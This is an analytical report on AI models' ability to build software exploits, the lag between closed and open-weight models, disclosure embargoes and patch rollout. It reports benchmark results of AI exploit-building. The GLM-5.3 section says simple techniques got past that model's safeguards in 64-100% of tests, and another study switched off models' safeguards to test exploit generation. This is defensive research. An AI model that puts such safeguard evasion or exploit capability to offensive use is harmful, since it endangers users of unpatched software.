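Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because it was skilled at building exploits, working attacks that use a vulnerability. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company worried most about the model's ability to combine the parts of an attack into a complete one. How long the restriction delayed attackers therefore depends on when an open-weight model could do the same.

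On 14 August 2026, 129 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so capable that it held back the parameters for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. This restricted release was far shorter than Anthropic's. On that schedule, anyone could download GLM-5.3 about 143 days after Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview.

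Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a benchmark built on vulnerabilities in part of Google's Chrome browser. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). A difference of six successes could easily be due to chance. On another Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of 100 tasks that both GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had failed. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, turned two publicly known flaws into a working exploit with eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in fees.

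GLM-5.3 also had weak safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got around them between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. This is why GLM-5.3 did more to end the delay than GPT-5.5, which was nearly as capable as Mythos Preview within weeks but which attackers could use only through OpenAI.

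The comparison comes from a company that sells closed models and has an interest in showing that open-weight ones are risky. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body at NIST, reached a similar conclusion about the lag. It had already found GLM-5.2 about as capable in cyber tasks as a closed model from February 2026, which agrees with AISI's result on short tasks. In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far for such tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

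The two four-month figures measure different things. One is the time between the releases of two models that happened to score alike on one benchmark. CAISI's figure compares GLM-5.3 with American systems in general, which had improved since April. Z.ai's own scores, which nobody has independently verified, show the same improvement. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, slightly above the 83.8% Z.ai gave for Mythos 5, Anthropic's newer restricted model, but only 54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench. The ExploitBench scores are much higher than 12% and 14%, probably because the benchmark also records progress toward an exploit.

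The gap was larger for longer attacks. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios, according to The Straits Times. The ability that had worried Anthropic in April became available to anyone, while the largest developers moved further ahead. These changes match the two effects that Pilz and colleagues described.

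This kind of delay also depends on more than one company. CAISI found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from another developer, outperformed GLM-5.2, which had led in June, and GLM-5.3 then overtook both. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 closed, defenders might have gained only the time until another developer published a comparable model.

### Why the cyber lag doesn't carry over to biology

In biology, the developers' warnings began earlier. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in the safety documentation for its deep research tool that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July, though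 it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help.

Defensive lead time can reasonably be measured from these dates, since a credible warning is enough to start it. The dates are poorly suited to measuring the open-weight lag, because that requires knowing when a closed model first had the capability, and neither company claimed to know this.

A randomized trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026 left it uncertain whether language models helped novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Among those who could use language models and the internet, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who could use only the internet. Only about nine people finished in all, so the trial could not have detected a modest effect on completion.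 When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that access to models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so access may have made no difference or even reduced success.

A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so developers can test cyber skills thousands of times and train models on the results, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. A laboratory experiment, by contrast, takes days or weeks and depends on materials, equipment and manual skill. An open-weight model that matches a closed one on written biology questions may give a novice the same advice, but this doesn't show how much either model helps in the laboratory. AISI also warns against applying its results to anything other than cyber capabilities.

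The real lag in biology could be longer or shorter than in cyber. Open-weight models may follow as quickly as they do overall if the danger lies mainly in written knowledge. They may take longer if it lies in practical guidance through failed experiments, because developers have no equally cheap way to train for that. Trials with people could help settle this, but they are slow. About six months passed between the end of the novice trial and its publication, which is longer than Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag, so open-weight models may have caught up with the models in the trial before the results were published.

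## How long does it take to fix a reported software flaw?

Software makers typically take one to four months to fix a privately reported flaw. Until they finish, most users depend on attackers not knowing about the flaw. In the exposure model, the time they take is the preparation period, L.

### From report to released fix

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the software's maker about a flaw before telling the public. The maker reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, writes a patch and tests it. The maker then releases the patch with an advisory, a notice that names the affected versions. The researcher publishes the technical details at the same time or a few weeks later.

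Much of this work takes place on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Maintainers there can draft an advisory in private and develop the fix in a temporary private copy of the code (Segal, Segal and colleagues, *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*, 2026). But a draft advisory has no field for an embargo or a disclosure date, according to the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), so the maintainer and the reporter have to agree on the timing themselves.

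The embargo has to cover the patch as well as the report, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* warns that attackers routinely do this within hours of a release. A filter that blocks the attack across a large network also reveals the flaw, because attackers can test which requests still get through.

### How long do makers get?

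| Who sets the limit | Time allowed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Linux distributions list | 14 days at most | Prefers 7 days or less |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Can change the date in unusual cases |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | Up to 14 more if a patch is nearly ready; 7 days in total if attackers already use the flaw |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | |

The limits differ partly because the organizations do different work. The Linux distributions list is a private mailing list for the groups that package Linux for users. By the time these groups hear of a flaw, a fix often exists, and they mainly need to build and test their own versions. CERT/CC, the coordination center whose break-in reports Arbaugh and colleagues studied, deals with makers of all kinds and tries to balance their need for time against the public's need to know. The Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers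 and passes them to the makers.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, adopted its deadline after its researchers had let makers choose the date for over a decade. Under that approach, many fixes took more than six months and some flaws were never fixed, according to Google Project Zero (2019). The team also had growing evidence that attackers were finding the same flaws.

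One objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that it helps attackers. Project Zero replies that a typical report covers only one part of a working attack, and anyone able to build the rest could usually find another flaw to use. That reply is weaker now than in 2019. Lbath and colleagues note that Claude Mythos Preview, starting from public patches, wrote exploits for browser engines within hours.

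In 2021 Project Zero began waiting 30 days after a timely fix before publishing details, to give users time to install it. In July 2025 it also began announcing each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the maker (Willis, 2025). The announcement names the maker, the product and the date the deadline expires, but does not describe the flaw. It alerts companies that build on the product and will have to distribute the fix themselves. Attackers can also learn from it which product to search for flaws, and this may matter more now that an AI model can do the searching.

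The 90-day limit itself was still in force in November 2026, but the Linux kernel's developers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

### Do deadlines make makers faster?

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied flaws recorded by CERT/CC and by SecurityFocus, a security website. They found that once a flaw became public, the software's maker was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If that likelihood is constant over time, a median wait of 100 days would fall to 40. Makers also patched more severe flaws faster, and open-source makers were faster than closed-source ones. The study was observational, so flaws that became public early may have differed in other ways.

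*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that sets a protected period before a flaw is disclosed and a software maker that decides when to release its patch. The maker pays for the patch but bears only part of the users' losses, so without pressure it typically releases the patch later than would be best for everyone.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a deadline corrects this. Suppose that preparing a patch in t days costs K/t, because faster work is more expensive, and that users lose a for each day without one. The total cost, K/t + at, is lowest at t = √(K/a). A maker that bears a quarter of users' losses minimizes K/t + at/4 instead, and takes twice as long. If the public body discloses the flaw on the date that minimizes total cost, and attacks then become at least four times as costly, the maker's share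 of each further day's losses is at least a, so it finishes by then.

This assumes the maker can finish the patch by then. If it can't, the missed deadline harms users. Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a longer protected period does not always produce a better patch, and that the best period is shorter when some users can protect themselves without a patch.

Project Zero's results fit the theory. It introduced the 14-day extension in February 2015. By its July 2025 count, makers have since fixed 85% of the flaws it reported within 90 days and another 12% during the extension. But it had no comparison group, and some makers put its reports ahead of others that came without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other fixes.

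### Measured fix times

The longest comparable record comes from the Zero Day Initiative, which publishes the date of each report and each release. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its 14,738 advisories. Among flaws that makers fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days each year from 2016 to 2026. The number of published vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but the annual median did not visibly change.

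None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, so the sample is weak evidence of how makers handle AI-found flaws. The latest quarter had a median of 148 days, the highest in the series and well past the 120-day limit. With only six weeks of data and 28 fixed flaws, that could be noise or the first sign of overload.

Google fixes flaws in its Chrome browser much faster. The median time to fix a flaw reported by outsiders was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When a report named an AI system as the finder, the fix took 16 to 26 days. Those reports may have been clearer, or the flaws easier to fix.

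Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of its reports, shows how much fix times vary between makers. By 3 November 2026, 46 of that year's reports had reached their 90-day deadline. Makers had fixed 37 of the flaws (80%) by the deadline and three more within two weeks after it. Six were still unfixed, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. The median time to fix was about 70 days, counting those six as slower than the rest. Each of four flaws in FreeType, a small library for displaying fonts, took at most four days to fix, and flaws in the Linux kernel took between 7 and 31 days. Samsung's phone division often took more than 70 days.

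Makers may plan their work around a coordinator's time limit, which would explain why median fix times fall close to it. Differences between products probably also matter. Chrome's developers control both the code and the updates, whereas a phone maker may have to wait for a chip supplier and then test the fix on many models.

### The DNS flaw of 2008

Early in 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a weakness in DNS, the internet's address lookup system, which runs on programs such as BIND. When a DNS server asks another server for an address, it accepts the first reply that carries the right identifying number, which has 65,536 possible values. An attacker could send forged replies with guessed numbers before the real reply arrived. Before Kaminsky's discovery, an attacker who failed generally had to wait until the server needed to ask again. Kaminsky saw that an attacker could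 avoid this wait by requesting a long series of invented names under the same domain, because each request allowed a new attempt. One success could redirect the whole domain.

On 31 March, 16 experts met at Microsoft's headquarters to plan a response. They decided to make servers send each question from a random port, which would give attackers a second number to guess. The flaw stayed secret until 8 July, more than three months later, when many makers released patches together.

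To give administrators more time, Kaminsky planned to withhold the details until a conference on 6 August, 29 days after the patch, and asked other researchers not to speculate in public. On 21 July, 13 days after the patch, a researcher who had not been told the details published a nearly correct guess, and a security company that knew them briefly posted a confirmation. Working attack code was public two days later.

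A small group with a shared plan could keep the flaw secret, but it couldn't stop experts from working out the flaw from the patch. The second part of the embargo was also harder on outsiders, because administrators had to urgently change equipment their networks depended on without the information they needed to judge the danger themselves.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Modern processors save time by running some instructions before confirming that they are needed. Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in which this leaves traces that a malicious program can use to read data it should not see, such as passwords. Google's Project Zero reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and they became public 216 days later, on 3 January 2018. That is the longest of the ten exceptions to its disclosure deadline that Project Zero lists among 2,103 cases.

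The embargo was long because chip makers, operating system developers, browser makers and cloud companies all had to make changes that worked together. Linux developers work in public, so they could not hide a large and poorly explained change to the way the system handles memory. Outsiders began to guess the reason, the press reported a serious chip flaw on 2 January, and the companies disclosed it six days earlier than planned. Some fixes were still faulty after seven months, and later in January Intel told customers to stop installing some of its updates because they made computers restart unexpectedly.

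Many organizations got advance notice of the flaws, but it was uneven. Large cloud companies had months to prepare, while smaller competitors learned of the flaws when they became public. The developers of FreeBSD, an operating system, heard only in late December, and the developers of OpenBSD, a related system, got no advance notice. The US government's own cyber response team found out from the public disclosure.

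A coordinator can reduce this unfairness by telling more people, but each additional person could leak the information. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include.

### Will somebody else find the same flaw?

Every embargo relies on the assumption that no attacker will find the flaw before the maker fixes it. During the Spectre and Meltdown embargo, two other teams independently found Meltdown. Both reported it to Intel, but an attacker could have found it too.

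Older estimates of how often a second party finds the same flaw differ widely. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) estimated that other people find about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, which implies about a 1.4% chance of a second discovery during a 90-day embargo. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) put the annual rate at 15–20% and found that 20% of Android flaws had a second finder within 90 days.

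The two studies measured rediscovery differently. Ablon and Bogart compared a private collection of exploits with public records, so they missed any rediscovery that remained secret, and the collection probably overrepresented flaws that were hard to find. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports about popular open-source programs, which many researchers search with similar tools. A flaw that an AI model finds in widely used code is more like the flaws Herr and colleagues studied, because anyone with a similar model can search the same code.

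### PHP2Shell and the case for shorter embargoes

In 2024 a developer noticed that PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites whose language is known, could behave unpredictably when it ran out of memory. Work on the problem stalled because nobody had shown how to attack it and the possible fixes threatened to break existing programs, according to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*. On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif showed that an attacker could use the problem to run code on a server without logging in. A fix for this flaw and a related one came out on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report and about two years after the developer first noticed the problem.

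Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that the PHP Foundation, which pays for much of PHP's development, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Since July its security team had also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

Others soon found the same flaw. Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* reports that OpenAI identified the same cause independently of Calif, and that the security company Wiz began investigating on 19 August and sent its findings on 24 August. Lee's *PHP vulnerabilities* describes Calif as working with OpenAI, so the safer example of independent rediscovery is Wiz's, which came 13 days after the first report. AI models helped specialists in these investigations.

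On 17 October, four days before the fix, someone tried the attack on a decoy server run by Amazon. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaw. The attacker could have found it independently or learned of it through a leak.

Leaks followed. On 20 October a consultant posted the flaws' identifiers online. He explained in Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* that he had heard there was no embargo. Calif published a demonstration video by mistake, and the software supplier Chainguard released repaired versions more than six hours early. Amazon and Cloudflare had received advance notice. Many organizations that had not, including French public bodies and the University of Vienna, took their websites offline while they waited for the patch or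 installed it.

Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* argues that fast AI discovery has made the usual 90-day window pointless. Lee instead calls the episode a victory for defenders, who found the flaws and prepared a fix before any known break-in. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that three weeks after the patch, attackers had made millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The embargo doesn't fully explain the low number of break-ins, because the attack was also hard to carry out on real servers.

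More frequent rediscovery does not by itself justify publishing sooner. Suppose attackers have a 20% chance of finding a flaw within 90 days, the rate Herr and colleagues measured for Android, and the fix takes 71 days, as PHP's did. If the researcher keeps the flaw secret until the fix is ready, attackers know about it for an average of about 6 days before the fix. If the researcher publishes on day 45 and the fix still takes 71 days, the average rises to about 28 days. If the earlier deadline leads the software's maker to finish the fix by day 45, the average falls to about 2 days.

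A shorter embargo therefore helps when the maker can work faster, or when users can protect themselves before a fix is ready, as the organizations that went offline did. The kernel developers' rule is relatively easy for them to follow, since they fixed Project Zero's 2026 reports within a month. PHP's maintainers had several people working on the fix full time, eventually through weekends, so a 45-day limit would probably have left most websites with a public flaw and no patch.

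## How long does a patch take to reach users?

In most of the studies below, a patch took several weeks to reach half of the machines that needed it and many months to reach nearly all of them. The exposure model uses a single half-life for this adoption stage, but real adoption often starts fast, then slows, and leaves some machines permanently unpatched.

### The adoption curve

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and secret keys. It became public in April 2014 together with a patch. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric and colleagues, 2014) used repeated scans of the internet to track vulnerable servers, and estimates that 24–55% of popular websites with encrypted connections were vulnerable at first. Among the million most visited websites, 11% of those with encrypted connections were still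 vulnerable two days after the disclosure, and 3% were still vulnerable after almost two months. *CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites the 3% figure to show how slowly patches spread.

These figures imply a half-life of less than two days at first and about a month later. Even so, Heartbleed is close to the best case, because the news covered it widely and an administrator could protect all of a website's visitors by updating a few servers.

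Programs on personal computers took longer. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa et al., 2015) tracked 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten popular programs, such as browsers and document readers, using five years of data from 8.4 million computers. For the median vulnerability, at most 14% of the vulnerable computers had the patch when an exploit appeared. According to Lbath and colleagues, silent updates, which install without asking the user, reached half of the vulnerable computers in 27 days, while manual updates took 41 days.

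Suppose that the share of unpatched computers falls exponentially and that attacks begin five days after the patch. With silent updates, which have a half-life of 27 days, 2^(−5/27), or about 88%, of computers are still unpatched on day 5. With manual updates, which have a half-life of 41 days, about 92% are. Silent updating therefore does little against the first attackers, but it reaches 90% coverage after about 90 days instead of 136. From day 5 onward, the average computer remains unpatched for about 34 days with silent updates and 54 with manual ones, a difference of 20 days. Delaying attacks by another five days would reduce exposure by only about four days.

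The data are more than a decade old, and many consumer programs now update by default. Organizations still tend to install patches on a schedule, which slows early patching as well as late patching. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* examined flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists them once there is reliable evidence of an attack. Organizations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of them, and patching picked up only after the first 30 days. About 8% remained open after a year, compared with the 1% that would have remained if half of the remaining flaws had been fixed every 55 days.

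The newest figures are no better. Verizon's 2026 report, cited by Lbath and colleagues, found that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. The report's median of 43 days to a full patch therefore probably covers only the vulnerabilities that organizations finished patching, so the typical wait is likely longer.

### Why organizations wait

Administrators test patches because some of them cause damage. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, open-source projects accepted 65% of the security updates that an automatic tool proposed, and 3% broke the build, meaning that the software could no longer be assembled. Patches can also be incomplete. In another study, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability, so users needed a second patch.

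Installing a patch often means restarting a machine. Offices can restart their laptops overnight, but hospitals have to take scanners out of service and factories have to stop production lines. Hospitals and factories usually wait for planned maintenance, which may be months away.

Many organizations also don't know what software they have. The same flawed code can be in several programs that are updated separately. Nappa and colleagues found 80 vulnerabilities that each affected code shared by two programs. The two programs' patches came out up to 118 days apart, with a median of 11 days, and many computers got one patch but not the other. Attackers could also exploit old copies of programs that people no longer used but had left on their computers.

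Warning operators about a flaw helps to some extent. After most of the Heartbleed patching was over, Durumeric and colleagues ran an experiment on about 150,000 machines that were still vulnerable. Operators who received a warning were nearly 50% more likely to patch than those who had not yet received one. Some machines therefore stayed unpatched because their operators didn't know about the problem, which is easier to fix than old equipment.

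The workload is also growing. Most publicly known vulnerabilities receive a CVE record, an entry in a shared public list. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. October had 16,949, nearly four times as many as January. No organization uses all the affected software, but each has to work out which records concern it.

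### Supplier chains and abandoned devices

A fix may have to pass through several suppliers before a user can install it. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, runs in cloud servers, phones and many other devices. Its developers first repair the main version and then the older versions they still maintain. Distributors such as Ubuntu and Android copy the fix into their own versions, and device makers build those into their products. The original fix is public throughout this process. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that copying a fix down this chain often takes dozens of days, and sometimes more than half a year, because somebody overlooked it.

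In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) measured the patch delay for 17 kernel vulnerabilities that they had confirmed an ordinary Android app could exploit. They traced each fix from the main Linux kernel to Google's monthly Android kernel releases, and then to the software on Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones.

| Destination of the fix | Cases in which it arrived | Median delay | Cases still open |
|---|---|---|---|
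| Google's monthly Android kernel versions | 201 | 21.5 days | 196, after a median of at least 147 days |
| Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones | 8 | 181 days | 9, after a median of at least 154 days |

A case is one vulnerability in one kernel version or phone model. The 181-day figure comes from only eight cases, but all eight took more than 60 days and seven took more than 90. It excludes the nine cases in which the phones still had no fix when the study ended, so the typical delay may be longer. For the kernel versions, including unfixed cases raises the median from 21.5 days to at least 71. These delays are counted only until Google releases the phone software, which users still have to install.

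Most of the delay came after Google had the fix. Each phone runs a dated version of the kernel that receives only selected fixes, so a phone can get regular updates and still lack a fix that has been public for months. For one flaw, a kernel version with the fix was available on 1 July 2026. Over the next 76 days, Google released three software updates for the Pixel 10 and changed its kernel twice, but the phone stayed vulnerable. In four of the eight completed cases, the fix arrived only when Google moved the phone to a different kernel version.

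One possible reason for the delay is that nobody marked the fixes as urgent. Only three of the 17 vulnerabilities appeared in Google's Android security bulletins, which list what phone makers need to repair. Fixes for two widely publicized flaws took a median of 96 days to get from the first suitable Android kernel version to the phones, compared with 161 days for the others. The groups had only three and five cases, so the difference could have other causes. Google develops Android and makes the Pixel itself, so manufacturers that depend on Google and separate chip suppliers may well be slower.

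Users get no patch at all when a supplier stops maintaining a product. Of 915 cases in which a monthly Android kernel version never received the fix, 661 involved versions that Google had stopped supporting before the fix existed. Owners of devices that depend on such versions can only replace or isolate the devices. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to supply security updates throughout a declared support period, and most of its duties apply from December 2027 (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026, *Certifying Ghosts*). Devices that stay in use after their support period ends will still go unpatched.

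### The 59 days before WannaCry

On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that WannaCry later used. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a working exploit that the NSA had developed for the flaw. WannaCry, a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself), appeared on 12 May.

Defenders had 31 days before the exploit became public and another 28 before the mass attack. NHS Digital sent its second alert two weeks after the leak, when any moderately skilled attacker could already use the exploit. By 14 May, 61 days after the patch, England's general practices had reached 44% coverage, which implies a half-life of about 73 days if they patched at a constant rate. The half-life before the attack was probably longer, because some practices may have patched during the weekend after it began. With the 27-day half-life of silent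 updates, coverage would have been about 79% by 14 May.

Microsoft released a patch for Windows XP only after the attack had started, so those machines could not be patched during the 59 days.

### Are attacks coming faster?

If attackers need less time than they used to, a patch may come too late even when users install it quickly. Several widely quoted data series show the time to exploit falling to zero or below, but others show almost no change.

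In Mandiant's data, attackers first used a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch in 2018–19, but only 5 days after it in 2023. By 2025 the estimate was seven days before the patch. The Zero Day Clock, a website that combines ten sources of data on exploits, shows an even larger fall. Mayoral-Vilches reports that its median time from disclosure to exploit was 771 days for vulnerabilities from 2018, 68 for 2021, 5.3 for 2023 and zero for 2025. The share exploited on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19% to 54%.

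Lbath and colleagues measured the time from a CVE record to a listing in CISA's catalogue. For vulnerabilities that CISA listed within 90 days of the record, the median was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, 24–30% of the listings came on or before the day of the record, and this share showed no trend. In 2026, public exploit code took a median of 5 days to appear, up from the usual 1 to 2 days since 2020.

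| Series | Starts at | Ends at | Result in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, mean | Patch | First observed attack | 63 (2018–19), 5 (2023), −7 (2025) |
| Zero Day Clock, median | Disclosure | First known exploit | 771 (2018), 5.3 (2023), 0 (2025) |
| EU vulnerability database, median | Publication | Listing as exploited | 202 (2021), 24 (2022), 5 (2023) |
| Lbath and colleagues, median | CVE record | CISA listing within 90 days | 2–5 every year since 2022 |

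#### Different events under one name

The four series end at different events. Someone may publish exploit code that no attacker ever uses, and CISA may list a flaw long after attacks began. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) collected public evidence on 3,758 exploited vulnerabilities and traced every date to its source. In their first attempt, 40% of the dates marked as exploitation were actually dates when someone published exploit code. After they corrected this, the number of vulnerabilities apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

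Even after the corrections, about two thirds of the exploitation dates were the dates when a catalogue listed the vulnerability. Only 875, less than a quarter, came from detecting attacks directly, nearly always with decoy machines. A catalogue may also add old cases in bulk. CISA listed 287 vulnerabilities on 3 November 2021, the day its catalogue opened, and attackers had been using some of them for years. Such entries make exploitation of older vulnerabilities look slower than it was, which exaggerates any later speed-up.

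#### Which vulnerabilities count

All these series include only vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. In the Zero Day Clock's data, these fell from about 1.5% of all vulnerabilities to less than 1%. A median of zero days from disclosure to exploitation therefore describes only this small group. As far as anyone knows, attackers never exploit most vulnerabilities.

The data for recent years also leaves out vulnerabilities that attackers are slow to exploit. Mayoral-Vilches copied the Zero Day Clock's data in July 2026, so it could include a 2018 vulnerability that attackers first exploited eight years later, but a 2025 vulnerability only if they exploited it within 18 months. Vulnerabilities from 2025 that attackers will first exploit in 2028 are missing, which lowers the median time to exploitation for 2025.

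Lbath and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every year the same 90-day limit, but the limit also removes slow cases from every year. If attackers had begun exploiting many vulnerabilities after three days instead of two years, the median among the fast cases might barely have changed. The EU database, where 1,628 of the 1,632 exploited entries are also in CISA's catalogue, suggests that this matters. Without a limit, the median time to listing fell from 24 days for vulnerabilities published in 2022 to 5 days for those published in 2023, while the median with the limit stayed between 2 and 5 days.

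#### Averages and rounding

Mandiant's series uses means, which a few early attacks can distort. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and one flaw 160 days before it, the mean is seven days before the patch and the median is ten days after it. Of the 138 exploited vulnerabilities from 2023 that Mandiant tracked, 97 were zero-days, which attackers exploited before a patch was available.

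Many sources record only the day of an event. If a disclosure and an attack share a date, the calculated interval is zero, even if the attack came first or followed 20 hours later. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy treated events with the same date as having no known order. After excluding listings added in bulk, they had 455 vulnerabilities with dates for both a patch and exploitation. The order was unknown for 89. The patch came first for 307, by a median of 188 days, and the evidence of exploitation came first for 59, by a median of 7.6 days. These intervals mostly compare the date of a catalogue listing with that of the first recorded fix, often from a Linux distributor, so they do not measure the true wait for a patch.

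#### What the series support

Between 2018 and 2023, attackers probably became faster at exploiting the vulnerabilities they chose. Mandiant's figures and the Zero Day Clock both show this, and the fall from 68 days to 5.3 is hard to explain by missing slow cases, because both groups had more than two years for such cases to appear. The evidence for another large drop since then is weak, because the later changes are only a few days and depend heavily on zero-days, rounding and incomplete years. Mayoral-Vilches works for a company that sells an AI defense system, but he notes that most of the fall happened before AI agents were in practical use.

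At the half-lives Nappa and colleagues measured, only about one computer in ten gets the patch in the first five days, so the difference between day 0 and day 5 is small for defenders. Faster patching still prevents many attacks, because the first attack is rarely the largest. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012, summarized by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy) found 18 zero-days in data from 11 million machines. Attackers had used them for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and after disclosure the number of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000.

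AI could shorten the time between a patch and the wave of attacks that follows. Wijayadi and colleagues gave AI agents compiled programs from before and after a security update, without the source code or a description of the flaw. The best agent reproduced the flaw in 88 of 100 tasks and produced a working exploit in 20. On a set of 20 tasks, it succeeded in 2 without the patched version and 5 with it. The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards, and the targets had no active defenders.

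Attack records do not yet show a comparable change. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents. They offer two explanations: defenders may have kept up with a larger number of serious flaws, or attackers may not yet use these systems widely or in ways that the catalogues capture. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using the catalogues. Better dates may come from reports under the Cyber Resilience Act, which since 11 September 2026 has required manufacturers to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. If the authorities publish those dates, researchers can use them instead of the day a catalogue added the flaw.

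## What did restricting Claude Mythos Preview achieve?

Anthropic's restriction gave selected defenders several months with Claude Mythos Preview before attackers could download a comparable model. Large software companies found and fixed many more flaws in that time than they had before. By November 2026, open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, had fixed only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Nobody yet knows whether the restriction prevented any attacks.

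### Who got access, and when?

In March 2026, several large companies were already using Mythos Preview to search for flaws. Anthropic made the program public on 7 April with *Project Glasswing* (2026), which named twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

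Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Anthropic expected other models to gain the same skills soon and wanted defenders to find such flaws first. It also wanted better safeguards before releasing any model of similar ability to the public.

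On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were among those with access. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3, nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, was due to become available for download less than three months later.

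The US government then interrupted access to Anthropic's newer models. In early June, Anthropic had introduced Mythos 5, which was limited to selected users, and Fable 5, which diverted some security requests. On 12 June, the government issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The Free Press Journal reports that the order took effect immediately and that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to block only foreign nationals. Glasswing partners also lost access, according to Red Hot Cyber.

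Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the government lifted the order on 30 June, a few days after authorizing a partial return of Mythos 5, and that Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The order did not name Mythos Preview, so partners still using the older model may have been able to continue.

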